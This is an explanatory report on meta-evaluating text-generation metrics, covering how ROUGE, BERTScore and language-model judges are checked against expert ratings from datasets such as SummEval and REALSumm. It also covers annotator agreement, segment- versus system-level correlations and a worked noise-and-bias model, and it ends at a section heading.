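# Validating automatic text-evaluation metrics against expert judgement with system-level Kendall tau-b

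## What validating a metric means

An automatic metric is a program that scores the quality of machine-written text, such as a translation or a news summary. Developers use metrics in place of human readers to judge whether one system writes better than another. A system is any model or method under evaluation, such as a summariser. Validating a metric, also called meta-evaluation, means checking that it leads developers to the conclusions human readers would have reached. Researchers usually give many systems the same source texts, called inputs, and have both the metric and people score the texts each system produces, called outputs. They then measure how closely the two sets of scores agree.

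Metrics exist because human judgement is slow and expensive. Louis and Nenkova (2013), in *Automatically Assessing Machine Summary Content Without a Gold Standard*, cite an estimate that comparing two summarisation systems by hand on a standard test set takes at least 17.5 hours. In that time, assessors read ten or more documents per input, write their own summary and compare the systems' summaries with it. Rating the outputs directly avoids the writing, but judges must rate again every time a developer changes the system. Many metrics need people only once, to write the references, which are the texts the metric compares outputs with. The developer can then rescore the system as often as needed.

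*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) sorts metrics into three families. ROUGE, BERTScore and language-model judges are examples, one from each family. ROUGE counts the words and short word sequences that an output shares with a reference. BERTScore pairs each word of the output with the most similar word of the reference, measuring similarity with vectors that a language model computes for each word in its context. A language-model judge is a language model that follows written instructions to score an output or pick the better of two.

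All of these are stand-ins for quality, and each goes wrong in its own way. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) show how word matching can fail. When the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR, two metrics from machine translation, score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", though only the latter means the same as the reference. The BERTScore metric is meant to fix this, but Oliva and colleagues point out that metrics of its family can rate a sentence and its negation as close. Language-model judges may reward an answer for its length. Nobody can tell from a metric's design how much such errors matter in practice, so someone has to compare its scores with people's.

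### Two tables of scores

Suppose N systems each write an output for the same M inputs. The metric's scores then form a table with one row per system and one column per input, and the human scores form a second table of the same shape. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, call the metric's table X and the human table Z. They used three such pairs of tables. One comes from a 2008 evaluation campaign and has 58 systems and 48 inputs. The other two come from SummEval and REALSumm, which are collections of human judgements on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news stories. Both have 100 inputs, with 16 systems in SummEval and 25 in REALSumm.

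An invented example with three systems and three inputs is small enough to work through by hand. The metric scores from 0 to 1, and the human judges score from 1 to 5.

| System | Metric, input 1 | Metric, input 2 | Metric, input 3 | Metric, mean | Human, input 1 | Human, input 2 | Human, input 3 | Human, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 | **0.36** | 4 | 5 | 3 | **4.00** |
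| B | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.38 | **0.40** | 3 | 4 | 4 | **3.67** |
| C | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.22 | **0.26** | 2 | 3 | 1 | **2.00** |

Averaging each row gives one metric score and one human score per system. The human scores rank the systems A, B, C, while the metric scores rank them B, A, C.

A rank correlation measures this partial agreement, and Kendall's does so by counting pairs of systems. Systems A, B and C make three pairs. The metric and the humans both rank A and B above C, but they disagree about the order of A and B. Kendall's correlation is the number of pairs ranked alike minus the number ranked oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, and exactly reversed rankings give −1. Kendall tau-b, the variant this report covers, adjusts the divisor when systems tie.

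When only a few systems are compared, Kendall's tau-b can take only a few values. In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), a study of metrics for Indian languages, every system-level Kendall value for a single task is 1.00, 0.33 or −0.33. Those are three of the four values possible with three untied systems. Most of the metrics scored 1.00, which the paper presents as a sign that they rank systems reliably. If the figures do come from three systems, this is weak evidence, because a metric that ranked three systems at random would score 1.00 one time in six.

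### Why compare rankings

A metric's score and a human rating have no common unit, so it is meaningless to ask whether 0.36 is the right score for a summary that people rate at 4. Even a metric's range can be an arbitrary result of how it was built. Raw BERTScore values fall in a narrow band, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version that spreads most of them between 0 and 1. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read without changing the order of the systems.

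The better argument for Kendall tau-b is that it matches how people use metrics. A typical paper reports that a new summariser scores higher than an older one and concludes that it is better. Kendall tau-b is based on the same comparison, whether system A is better than system B, made for every pair of systems. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) chose it for this reason in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*.

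Counting pairs also gives a figure that is easy to interpret. Alongside a rank correlation, Louis and Nenkova report pairwise accuracy, the percentage of pairs that the metric orders as people do, which they say was inspired by Kendall's coefficient. In the 2008 data, the 58 systems form 1,653 pairs. ROUGE-2, the version of ROUGE that counts two-word sequences, ordered 1,452 of them, or 88%, as the human scores did. If no pair is tied, that corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.76, which may impress readers more than the equivalent fact that the metric orders one pair in eight the wrong way round.

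Converting scores to ranks discards the size of the gaps between systems. In the example above, the judges put A a third of a point ahead of B and two points ahead of C. Ranking B above A is a small error, since the judges' order might well have been reversed on another set of inputs. Ranking C above A would be a gross error, but Kendall's count gives both errors the same weight.

### Choices that every study makes

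Two studies can both report "the correlation of ROUGE with human judgement" and mean quite different quantities, because the number depends on at least five decisions.

The first question is whose judgements to use. Louis and Nenkova describe an experiment in which paid online workers rated eight summarisers that trained assessors had already judged. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.62. The workers were swayed by how well a summary read, and they tended to give high marks to a crude baseline that copied an opening paragraph, although the assessors had ranked it low. The same problem arises in translation. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) cites work in which the choice of annotators and rating protocol substantially changed the human ranking of systems.

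The choice of quality dimension, the aspect of the text that the judges rate, also matters. SummEval has separate ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. *Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task* (Dang and Owczarzak, 2008) shows how much rankings can differ between dimensions. The 58 systems already mentioned included another copying baseline, which returned the first sentences of the most recent document. It ranked first for readability but fiftieth on the pyramid score, a human measure of content. (For a pyramid score, annotators list the facts in several reference summaries, give more weight to facts that more of the references contain, and check which of them the output includes.) A metric produces only one ranking of the systems, so it could not place this baseline correctly for both readability and content.

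The same scores can give different correlations depending on the level of comparison. In the invented table, the metric and the judges rank the three outputs identically on inputs 1 and 3, and differ over one pair on input 2. Averaging the three separate correlations gives a segment-level correlation of 0.78. Averaging the scores first and then correlating them, as above, gives a system-level correlation of 0.33. In real data the system-level correlation is usually the higher one, because averaging over many inputs hides many individual mistakes. Louis and Nenkova tested a metric that compares the words of a summary with the words of its source, and found a system-level correlation of 0.88 with pyramid scores. The same metric correlated significantly with the human scores on only 35 of 48 individual inputs.

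The choice of coefficient is partly convention. Pearson's correlation measures how nearly the two sets of scores fall on a straight line, Spearman's compares each system's position in the two rankings, and Kendall's compares the number of system pairs that the rankings order the same way with the number they order oppositely. Their values are not interchangeable. For an entry named CIST1, NIST's *AESOP Results* list correlations of 0.113 (Pearson), 0.179 (Spearman) and 0.078 (Kendall), all from the same comparison with pyramid scores. Practice is still mixed. *DiffScore* (2026), which introduces a new metric, uses Pearson and Spearman for systems and Kendall for individual outputs.

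The set of systems comes last, and readers probably overlook it most often. The 2008 evaluation included summaries by eight human writers as well as those of the automatic systems. Dang and Owczarzak found a Pearson correlation between ROUGE-2 and the pyramid score of 0.946 across the automatic systems, but only 0.276, which was not statistically significant, across the eight people. The second figure is very uncertain because it is based on so few people, but a metric that separates poor summarisers from middling ones may still be of little use among good ones. Correlations can also vary widely when there are few systems. In the translation data that Zhang and colleagues used, one variant of BERTScore had a Pearson correlation with human scores of 0.998 over five Czech-to-English systems and 0.054 over five Turkish-to-English systems.

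Researchers have seldom made the same choices here. Oliva and colleagues tabulate how each well-known metric was first tested, and hardly any two rows match in task, data, level and coefficient. The original papers all report good correlations, but readers cannot use them to determine which metric is better.

### Where the practice came from

The method developed in public evaluation campaigns, where many teams ran their systems on the same inputs and one organiser paid for the judging. For summarisation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the Document Understanding Conference (DUC) from 2001 and continued it as the Text Analysis Conference (TAC). In the early years, assessors compared each output with a single reference, and analyses of the scores showed that the judge's identity influenced them more than any other factor. The human scores therefore had to be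 improved before metrics could be validated against them. The pyramid score, which normally draws on four references, became standard in 2005 partly to address this problem.

Machine translation metrics developed in parallel with those for summarization, and Goldstein, Lavie and colleagues (2005) described BLEU and ROUGE as counterparts when they invited both fields to a joint workshop on evaluation measures. WMT, the translation field's yearly set of shared tasks, came to include one that compares metric scores with human scores. Zhang and colleagues used 149 systems in 14 translation directions from the 2018 edition and followed its standard practice of reporting Pearson and Kendall correlations.

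In 2009 NIST also turned the validation of summarisation metrics into a contest, Automatically Evaluating Summaries of Peers (AESOP), with rules set out in its *TAC 2009 AESOP Task Guidelines* (2009). Each team received the summaries from that year's campaign and returned a score for every one. NIST averaged the scores for each summariser and correlated these means with two human measures, using all three coefficients. To make up for some of what a rank correlation discards, NIST also checked, for every pair of summarisers, whether the metric found a statistically significant difference where the human scores did, and whether the two contradicted each other. The following year, nine teams entered 24 metrics in total, according to Owczarzak and Dang's *Overview of TAC 2010 Summarization Track AESOP Task* (2010).

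Louis and Nenkova took their data from these campaigns, and in 2013 they called correlation with human scores "the norm" for validating a metric, which it still is. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) sets up the same two tables to test metrics on stories in which a model has filled a gap. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026) also describes correlation as standard practice, but proposes replacing it with regression.

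The DUC and TAC test sets were small, and assessors judged every output of the systems they evaluated, so the metric's average and the human average covered the same inputs. The CNN/Daily Mail test set has 11,490 inputs, and in SummEval and REALSumm people judged outputs for only 100 of them. Researchers continued to average both scores over the judged inputs alone, a practice that Deutsch and colleagues (2022) suspect is left over from DUC. But developers who publish a new summariser report its ROUGE score over all 11,490 inputs. Validation studies therefore test different averages from the ones developers rely on, and the two can rank the systems differently. Deutsch and colleagues recommend averaging the metric's scores over the whole test set and the human scores over the judged inputs.

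## Collecting expert judgements of coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance

*SummEval* is a common source of human ratings for validating metrics on news summaries. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) wanted judgements of recent neural systems, because the DUC and TAC judgements covered older systems whose summaries scored lower. They picked 100 articles at random from the CNN/Daily Mail test set and collected the summaries that 16 systems, published between 2017 and 2019, had produced for them. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, completing 12,800 forms with four scores each.

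Judges saw each article with its summaries in sets of five. Each set included the reference summary as a common point of comparison. The grouping and order varied randomly between judges, so no system benefited from always appearing first or next to a poor summary.

The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had to have completed at least 10,000 approved tasks, have an approval rate of 97% or more, and be in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia. They earned about $12 an hour. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarisation and the third a senior thesis on it. "Expert" here therefore means someone who knows summarisation research, and none of the three was chosen for experience as an editor or journalist.

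### What the judges rated

The instructions on the rating form defined the four dimensions roughly as follows.

- **Relevance:** does the summary contain all the important points of the article, and only those? Judges also had to mark down repetition and excess detail.
- **Consistency:** do the facts in the summary match the facts in the article? Invented facts lower the score.
- **Fluency:** are the individual sentences well written and grammatical?
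- **Coherence:** do the sentences fit together as a whole? The definition follows the old DUC guidelines, under which a summary "should build from sentence to sentence".

Judges can rate fluency and coherence from the summary alone, but they need the source article to rate consistency and relevance. A summary can also do well on one dimension and badly on another. Fabbri and colleagues print several summaries of a story about a guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace. One has its facts right but contains the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". Another reads smoothly but claims that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover".

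| Summary | Judges | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "camera camera camera" | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| | Crowd | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| "caught on a manhole cover" | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| | Crowd | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

The experts' scores separate the two faults cleanly. The crowd's scores hardly do.

The references were mixed in with the other summaries, so the experts rated them too, and they scored poorly. Their average consistency was 4.47, lower than all but three systems. Many CNN/Daily Mail references are bullet points strung together, and some include links to other stories. One that ends by inviting the reader to click for Manchester United news got 5.0 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. These low ratings are a problem for metrics such as ROUGE, which give a system's summaries higher scores for resembling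 the references.

### How far the judges agreed

Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between judges with the disagreement that chance would produce. For ratings on a numerical scale,

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

Observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two judges' ratings of the same summary. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data, whichever summaries they belong to. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. A common rule of thumb is to require at least 0.667.

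The crowd workers' agreement reached an alpha of 0.49, while the experts, working alone, reached only 0.41. In a second round, each expert reviewed any of their scores that lay more than two points from another expert's when the other two experts were within a point of each other. Where the scores were far apart without a clear outlier, all three experts reviewed them. The experts' alpha after this round was 0.71, and later studies use the scores from this round.

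In the second round, the experts could see one another's first-round scores. Suppose three experts score a summary 1, 4 and 5 for consistency. The first expert might reread the article, find the claim they had doubted, and correct their score to 4. Or they might still have doubts but move to 4 because two colleagues disagreed. Both changes raise alpha by the same amount, but only the correction makes the score more accurate. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure could pull scores towards the first-round average, and say they encouraged the experts to stay critical.

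The figure of 0.71 therefore measures how well the published scores agree after consultation. The figure of 0.41 is a better estimate of how well three new experts would agree if they worked separately. The difference matters more for coherence and relevance, which are partly matters of taste, than for consistency, where a judge can check a claim against the article. The experts still disagreed most on coherence and relevance after the second round.

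Later projects have copied the two-round design. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), three raters discussed every pair of scores that differed by two points or more until the gap was one point or less. Average agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.86, but it was almost certain to rise because the rule removed the large disagreements. A study that uses this procedure should publish both rounds so readers can see how much of the final agreement existed before the discussion.

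Weak agreement on individual summaries matters less once the scores are averaged by system. Fabbri and colleagues cite earlier work in which inconsistent annotation changed the ranking of individual summaries but left the ranking of systems stable. In *How to Find Strong Summary Coherence Measures?*, Steen and Markert (2022) treated the coherence scores of the SummEval expert who agreed least with the others as if a metric had produced them. That expert's ranking of the systems had a Kendall correlation of 0.91 with the human ranking, but the expert ordered only 77% of pairs of summaries of the same article correctly. Both figures use second-round scores, so they probably overstate the experts' reliability somewhat.

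### Experts and crowd workers

Fabbri and colleagues averaged the crowd workers' scores and the experts' scores for each summary and found that the Pearson correlation between the two sets of averages was close to zero. Yet the crowd workers had agreed with one another slightly better than the experts did in their first round. Judges can agree because they share a bias, so a high alpha does not prove that they measured the intended quality.

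The spread of the crowd workers' ratings looked much the same on all four dimensions, which suggests that workers formed one general impression of each summary and used it to score every dimension. In the example above, they also marked down the repetitive summary for consistency, although its facts were correct.

SummEval cannot show whether the problem lay with the workers or with the rating form. A translation study comes closer because different groups of raters used the same form. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators rate the same translations from 0 to 6. For English to German, they included three human translations, one of them a deliberately free paraphrase. The professionals ranked all three above every machine translation. The crowd workers ranked the paraphrase fifth out of ten, and WMT's own evaluation,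 by a mix of researchers and translators, had ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues suspect that less skilled raters prefer literal translations because they are easy to check.

This shows that untrained crowd workers struggle with broad questions such as "how coherent is this?", but they can still be useful. Several projects have got better results from them by asking narrower questions.

### How close together the systems are

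SummEval's table of expert averages lists 17 systems, one more than the paper's text mentions. They include two versions of a model called Pegasus and a baseline that copies the article's first three sentences. The 17 systems form 136 pairs, and the last column below counts the pairs whose averages, as printed to two decimals, differ by less than 0.1 point.

| Dimension | Lowest system | Median | Highest system | Pairs closer than 0.1 |
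|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 2.28 | 3.44 | 4.18 | 18 |
| Consistency | 3.27 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 53 |
| Fluency | 3.65 | 4.81 | 4.94 | 56 |
| Relevance | 3.15 | 3.82 | 4.27 | 18 |

On consistency, ten of the 17 systems average between 4.90 and 4.99, and those ten account for 45 of the close pairs. Each average rests on 300 ratings (100 summaries, three experts), so a gap of 0.01 amounts to three rating points. One expert giving one summary 2 instead of 5 can close it. A Kendall correlation ignores the size of the gaps, so these pairs count as much as widely separated ones. For about four in ten pairs on consistency and fluency, the metric is therefore compared with an order that the expert ratings barely establish.

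Systems' scores are further apart on coherence and relevance than on consistency and fluency, but individual experts agreed least on coherence and relevance. A researcher who chooses either of these dimensions for its larger gaps between systems therefore has to accept more disagreement between experts.

Compression also affects alpha. Suppose two judges rate ten summaries, agreeing on nine and differing by one point on the tenth. If their ratings cover the scale evenly, with two summaries at each level, alpha is 0.97. If every rating is 5 except for a single 4, alpha is 0, because the observed disagreement is the same as before but the expected disagreement has shrunk to match it. A low alpha on consistency or fluency may therefore mean only that nearly every summary was good.

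### Counting facts instead of rating

Judges who rate on a five-point scale must each decide what a 3 means. The pyramid method avoids this by having judges check whether particular facts are present, but it needs trained annotators and several reference summaries. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (Shapira, Gabay and colleagues, 2019) simplified the method so that crowd workers could use it. Zhang and Bansal (2021) explain in *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* that the lightweight version no longer merges facts that appear in several references or weights them by how often they appear. It samples a fixed number of facts for each input and scores each summary by the share it contains.

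REALSumm uses a variant for data with a single reference. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, split each reference into short facts themselves, about 10.5 on average and never more than 16. Four crowd workers then marked whether each fact was present in a system's summary, and the majority vote decided the label. One reference, about a football match between Bayern Munich and Porto, has 13 facts, including "Bayern Munich won 6 - 1" and "Bayern Munich reached semi-finals". The workers found seven of the 13 in the BART system's summary, for a score of 0.54.

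Alpha was 0.66 in REALSumm, but only after Bhandari and colleagues dropped, for each article, the worker who most often disagreed with the majority. This reduced the number of annotations from 10,000 to 7,742. Like SummEval's second round, this filtering removes honest disagreement as well as careless work.

RoSE, a larger collection, reached 0.76. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, wrote what they call atomic content units, which are single facts with only as much context as a reader needs to understand them. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test matched the units against the summaries of 28 systems on three datasets. The basic score is again the share of units found. Since a longer summary can collect more units just by being long, a second version multiplies the score by a penalty when the summary is longer than the reference:

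penalty = exp((1 − summary length / reference length) / a).

Liu and colleagues chose the constant a so that the penalised scores no longer rose with length.

The same pool of workers also answered simpler questions. On 100 articles, they rated summaries from 12 systems from 1 to 5 in three ways: by general preference without seeing the article, by how well the summary covered the article's important information, and by similarity to the reference. The coverage question is close to SummEval's relevance question. Alpha for the coverage ratings was only 0.22. At system level, these ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with the preferences of workers who had not seen the article, 0.88 with summary length, and −0.09 with the penalised fact counts. Workers asked to judge coverage seem mostly to have given high scores to long summaries that looked good.

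SummEval's experts may be less prone to this, since length has a Kendall correlation of only 0.16 with their relevance scores. But SummEval has no ratings made without the article, so nobody can run the same check on it.

Fact counting suits a study of whether metrics detect the selection of content, particularly metrics that compare an output with a reference. It cannot replace judgements of coherence, consistency and fluency, because it does not penalise a muddled order, invented claims or ungrammatical sentences as long as the expected facts are present. It also relies on the reference to determine what is important, which is a problem when the reference contains advertisements for other articles. Researchers write the facts once and can reuse them, but people must still check each new system's summaries for those facts.

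### Marking errors

Another alternative, from translation research, is the Multidimensional Quality Metrics framework (MQM). Annotators highlight errors in a translation and give each one a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. In the version by Freitag and colleagues, a major error adds 5 points to the score, a minor error adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse scores 25. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 25. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined a stable ranking of systems with the ability to tell them apart.

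This protocol forces raters to point to the fault, which makes it harder to penalise a translation merely for being free. It also shows why one system beats another. It is expensive because it needs professional translators who can see the whole document. Agreement is still moderate. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, and describes this as significantly better than the agreement for scalar ratings.

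Detailed error marking is often not worth paying for when the goal is to rank systems. Professionals who gave a simple 0-to-6 rating produced nearly the same system ranking as those who marked errors, and Freitag and colleagues consider such ratings sufficient for an evaluation campaign. Error marking is more useful when systems are very close. Two Chinese-to-English systems that differed by 0.04 on the simple scale differed by 0.19 in error points. The units are different, so the larger difference means little by itself, but a developer can look up which errors produced it.

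Raters also differed in severity. Their average error scores varied by about 20% either side of the mean for English to German and 30% for Chinese to English. Freitag and colleagues handled this by having whoever rated a document rate all ten systems' translations of it. A harsh rater then lowers every system's score and leaves the ranking mostly intact.

### Asking which of two is better

Judges can say which of two outputs they prefer instead of scoring each one. This suits a comparison between two versions of one system. *LLM-ReSum* (2026), for example, has a language model revise its own summaries and asks evaluators to compare the first draft with the revision. The evaluators' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.78.

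Pairwise comparison becomes impractical with many systems. Comparing every pair of the 17 systems in SummEval would take 136 comparisons per article, against 17 ratings per dimension. Ranking several outputs at once takes less work, and was WMT's official method from 2008 to 2016. The researcher must then convert the preferences into one number per system, such as the share of comparisons it wins, before computing a system-level correlation.

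An overall preference also does not show the reasons for it. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, asked crowd workers both to rank summaries and to rate them on separate dimensions. The workers ranked human summaries above those of five recent language models in 66% to 90% of comparisons, and rated them higher for informativeness and faithfulness. But they rated summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 higher than the human ones for coherence. A metric that measured coherence perfectly would therefore look inaccurate if researchers validated it against the overall ranking.

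### Choosing the texts to judge

SummEval drew its 100 articles at random, while REALSumm chose its 100 by a different method. Random sampling favours no type of article, but a sample of 100 can still over-represent some types by chance. On average, it would contain 20 articles from the hardest fifth of the test set, and anything from 12 to 28 would be unremarkable.

Bhandari and colleagues used stratified sampling to keep roughly the same balance of easy and hard articles as in the whole test set. They sorted the articles by the average score that a metric gave to all the systems' summaries, treating a low average as a sign of a difficult article. They then divided the test set into five equal bins and drew four articles from each. Repeating this with five metrics gave 100 articles. However, ROUGE, BERTScore and a similar metric called MoverScore defined the difficulty, and these were among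 the metrics under test. The sampling therefore does not control for kinds of difficulty that they miss. For a study of a new metric, a property that no metric computes, such as length or topic, would be a safer basis for the bins.

For long documents, the way judgements are spread also affects the accuracy of system scores. Freitag and colleagues simulated a budget of 900 ratings and got more accurate scores by rating three consecutive sentences in each of many documents than by rating longer stretches of fewer documents. Rating the same sentences for every system improved accuracy further. They estimated that reaching an expected Kendall correlation of 0.9 with the ranking from their full data would take 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

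One hundred articles is a small sample for telling similar systems apart. In RoSE, the chance of detecting a real difference between two systems one to two points apart on ROUGE-1 was about 20% with 100 articles and about 50% with 500.

### Judging summaries by language models

Some recent studies have kept SummEval's four dimensions. For *References Matter* (2025), three Master's students in computational linguistics rated summaries of 48 documents from 12 genres. The summaries were written by people and by four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models' average scores were even closer together than those of SummEval's systems. Coherence ranged from 4.42 to 4.75, compared with a spread of almost two points in SummEval, and fluency ranged from 4.68 to 4.82. *References Matter* warns that the four dimensions miss some of what makes a good summary, especially across genres.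 *Learning Faster with Better Tokens* (2026) also uses the four dimensions, with 12 annotators but only 20 medical summaries, and notes that evaluation by domain experts is hard to sustain on a larger scale.

Other studies have changed these four dimensions. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues replaced consistency, fluency and relevance with faithfulness, conciseness and informativeness, and required an alpha of at least 0.7. The 2025 study of opinion summaries, which used two rounds of rating, kept fluency, coherence and relevance, renamed consistency as faithfulness, and added three dimensions for product reviews, such as whether the summary covers the aspects that reviewers discuss. Shen and Wan (2023) had earlier replaced all four dimensions for opinion summaries in *OpinSummEval*. Because reviews contradict one another, a summary cannot simply be consistent with its source, so they asked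 instead whether it reflects the main sentiment about each aspect. Their two annotators agreed closely, with Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, ranging from 0.78 to 0.91.

Some datasets have replaced content ratings with checks of individual facts. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), annotators verified facts in English and Chinese summaries and matched them with a list of key facts. Alpha was 0.58 for verification and 0.79 for matching, so annotators can still disagree considerably on yes-or-no questions about facts.

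The definitions of these four qualities can also differ between papers. Wu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?*, apply all four to descriptions of computer code, on a scale from 0 to 4. They define coherence as whether the description captures the code's main functionality and logic without unrelated content, and they define consistency in almost the same way. Their "coherence" is a different quality from coherence in SummEval, so readers comparing metrics' correlations across papers need to check the wording that the judges saw.

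Few of the new datasets can support a system-level correlation. *References Matter* has new ratings for only four language models, which make six pairs, so it leaves those ratings out of its system-level analysis. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* compares six sources, five models and the human writers, which make 15 pairs. The 2025 opinion dataset is an exception, with 14 models and 50 products, but it covers only product reviews. For news, researchers still use SummEval. In November 2026, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* tested two current language models as judges against SummEval's expert scores, on summaries written by systems from 2017 to 2019.

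## Choosing between system-level and segment-level agreement

Once the metric and the judges have scored the same outputs, the researcher has to choose among four usual ways of comparing the scores. In the formulas below, xᵢⱼ is the metric's score for the output of system i on input j, and zᵢⱼ is the human score for the same output. The subscript on "corr" shows what varies within each correlation, so corrᵢ is computed across systems and corrⱼ across inputs. The last column gives the result of each formula for the invented table of three systems and three inputs, with Kendall tau-b as the coefficient.

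| Grouping | Formula | What it compares | Invented table |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-level | corrᵢ(meanⱼ xᵢⱼ, meanⱼ zᵢⱼ) | Systems' average scores | 0.33 |
| Within input | meanⱼ corrᵢ(xᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ) | Different systems' outputs for the same input | 0.78 |
| Within system | meanᵢ corrⱼ(xᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ) | One system's outputs for different inputs | 0.61 |
| Pooled | corrᵢⱼ(xᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ) | Every output with every other output | 0.65 |

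All except the first are kinds of segment-level correlation. A fifth possible grouping averages each input's scores over the systems and then correlates these averages across inputs. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) excludes it because it may only reflect how difficult the inputs are.

Pooling uses every pair of outputs, but few of those pairs are of practical interest. The 17 systems in SummEval's table wrote 1,700 summaries of 100 articles. Fewer than 6% of the pairs of summaries come from the same system, and fewer than 1% are about the same article. In the other 93%, both the system and the article differ. A metric can do well on such pairs just by detecting which inputs are easy. In an extreme example from WMT 2024, two control metrics gave every translation of the same segment the same score, so their scores could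 not separate good translations from bad ones. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), a study of translation metrics, still ranks them 13th and 15th out of 26 for English to German by pooled Pearson correlation.

### Conflicting names

Only "system-level" has a settled meaning. Papers use the following names for the other three groupings.

| Grouping | Names in use |
|---|---|
| Within input | input-level, summary-level, sample-level, segment-level, group-by-item |
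| Within system | item-level, intra-system, group-by-system |
| Pooled | global, summary-level, no-grouping |

The term "summary-level" causes the most confusion. Deutsch and colleagues (2021) use it for the within-input correlation. Steen and Markert use it for the pooled correlation, as does *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025), which calls the within-input correlation "sample-level". In *Assessing the Effect of Inconsistent Assessors on Summarization Evaluation*, Owczarzak, Rankel and colleagues (2012) use it for the average of per-assessor correlations, each computed over all the summaries that assessor scored.

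The meaning of "item" also varies between papers. Gao and colleagues' item-level correlation compares one system's outputs for different inputs, while "group-by-item" in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compares different systems' outputs for one input. Readers therefore need to check the formula, but Gao and colleagues complain that some papers do not describe their grouping clearly enough to work it out. Practice has varied even within WMT, which used one segment-level grouping in 2021, three in 2022 and one in 2023.

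The choice affects which metric comes out best. Gao and colleagues ranked 32 metrics on SummEval using each of the four ways of grouping scores with each of three correlation coefficients (Pearson, Spearman and Kendall). No two of the 12 combinations gave the same ranking, and changing the grouping altered the rankings more than changing the coefficient did.

### Noise and bias

A simple model shows how much averaging over inputs improves a metric's agreement with people, and where it stops helping.

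Suppose systems differ in true quality, with a variance of 0.1. The metric's score for an output is the system's quality plus random noise with a variance of 1. The human score is the same quality plus separate noise, also with a variance of 1. The two scores share only the system's quality, so their covariance is 0.1, and each has a total variance of 1.1. The expected Pearson correlation across single outputs from different systems is

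0.1 / 1.1 = 0.09.

Averaging 100 outputs per system cuts the variance of the noise from 1 to 0.01 and leaves the variance in quality as it was. The expected correlation between the systems' averages is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01) = 0.91.

Now give the metric a fixed bias. It scores every output of some systems too high and every output of others too low, perhaps because some systems write longer summaries. Let the bias have a variance of 0.1 and be unrelated to quality. The variance of the metric's scores becomes 1.2 on single outputs and 0.21 on averages. The two correlations are then

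0.1 / √(1.2 × 1.1) = 0.09 on single outputs, and

0.1 / √(0.21 × 0.11) = 0.66 on averages.

Averaging removes noise but not bias, so even with unlimited inputs the biased metric's system-level correlation would reach only 0.71, while the unbiased metric's would approach 1. If all the quantities are normally distributed, the system-level correlations of 0.91 and 0.66 correspond to Kendall correlations of about 0.73 and 0.46. The unbiased metric would then put 86% of pairs of systems in the same order as the human averages, and the biased one 73%. The bias barely changes the correlation on single outputs because it is small compared with the noise, so a researcher who looked only at single outputs would miss it.

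The variances are invented, and the model omits quality differences between a system's individual outputs, such as which summaries came out garbled. Real metrics may also track these differences. Suppose that they make up 0.3 of each score's noise variance and that both the metric and the judges detect them. Without bias, the correlation on single outputs then rises from 0.09 to 0.36, but the system-level correlation rises only from 0.91 to 0.94. A high system-level correlation is therefore poor evidence that a metric can tell a better output from a worse one.

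### Both levels in real data

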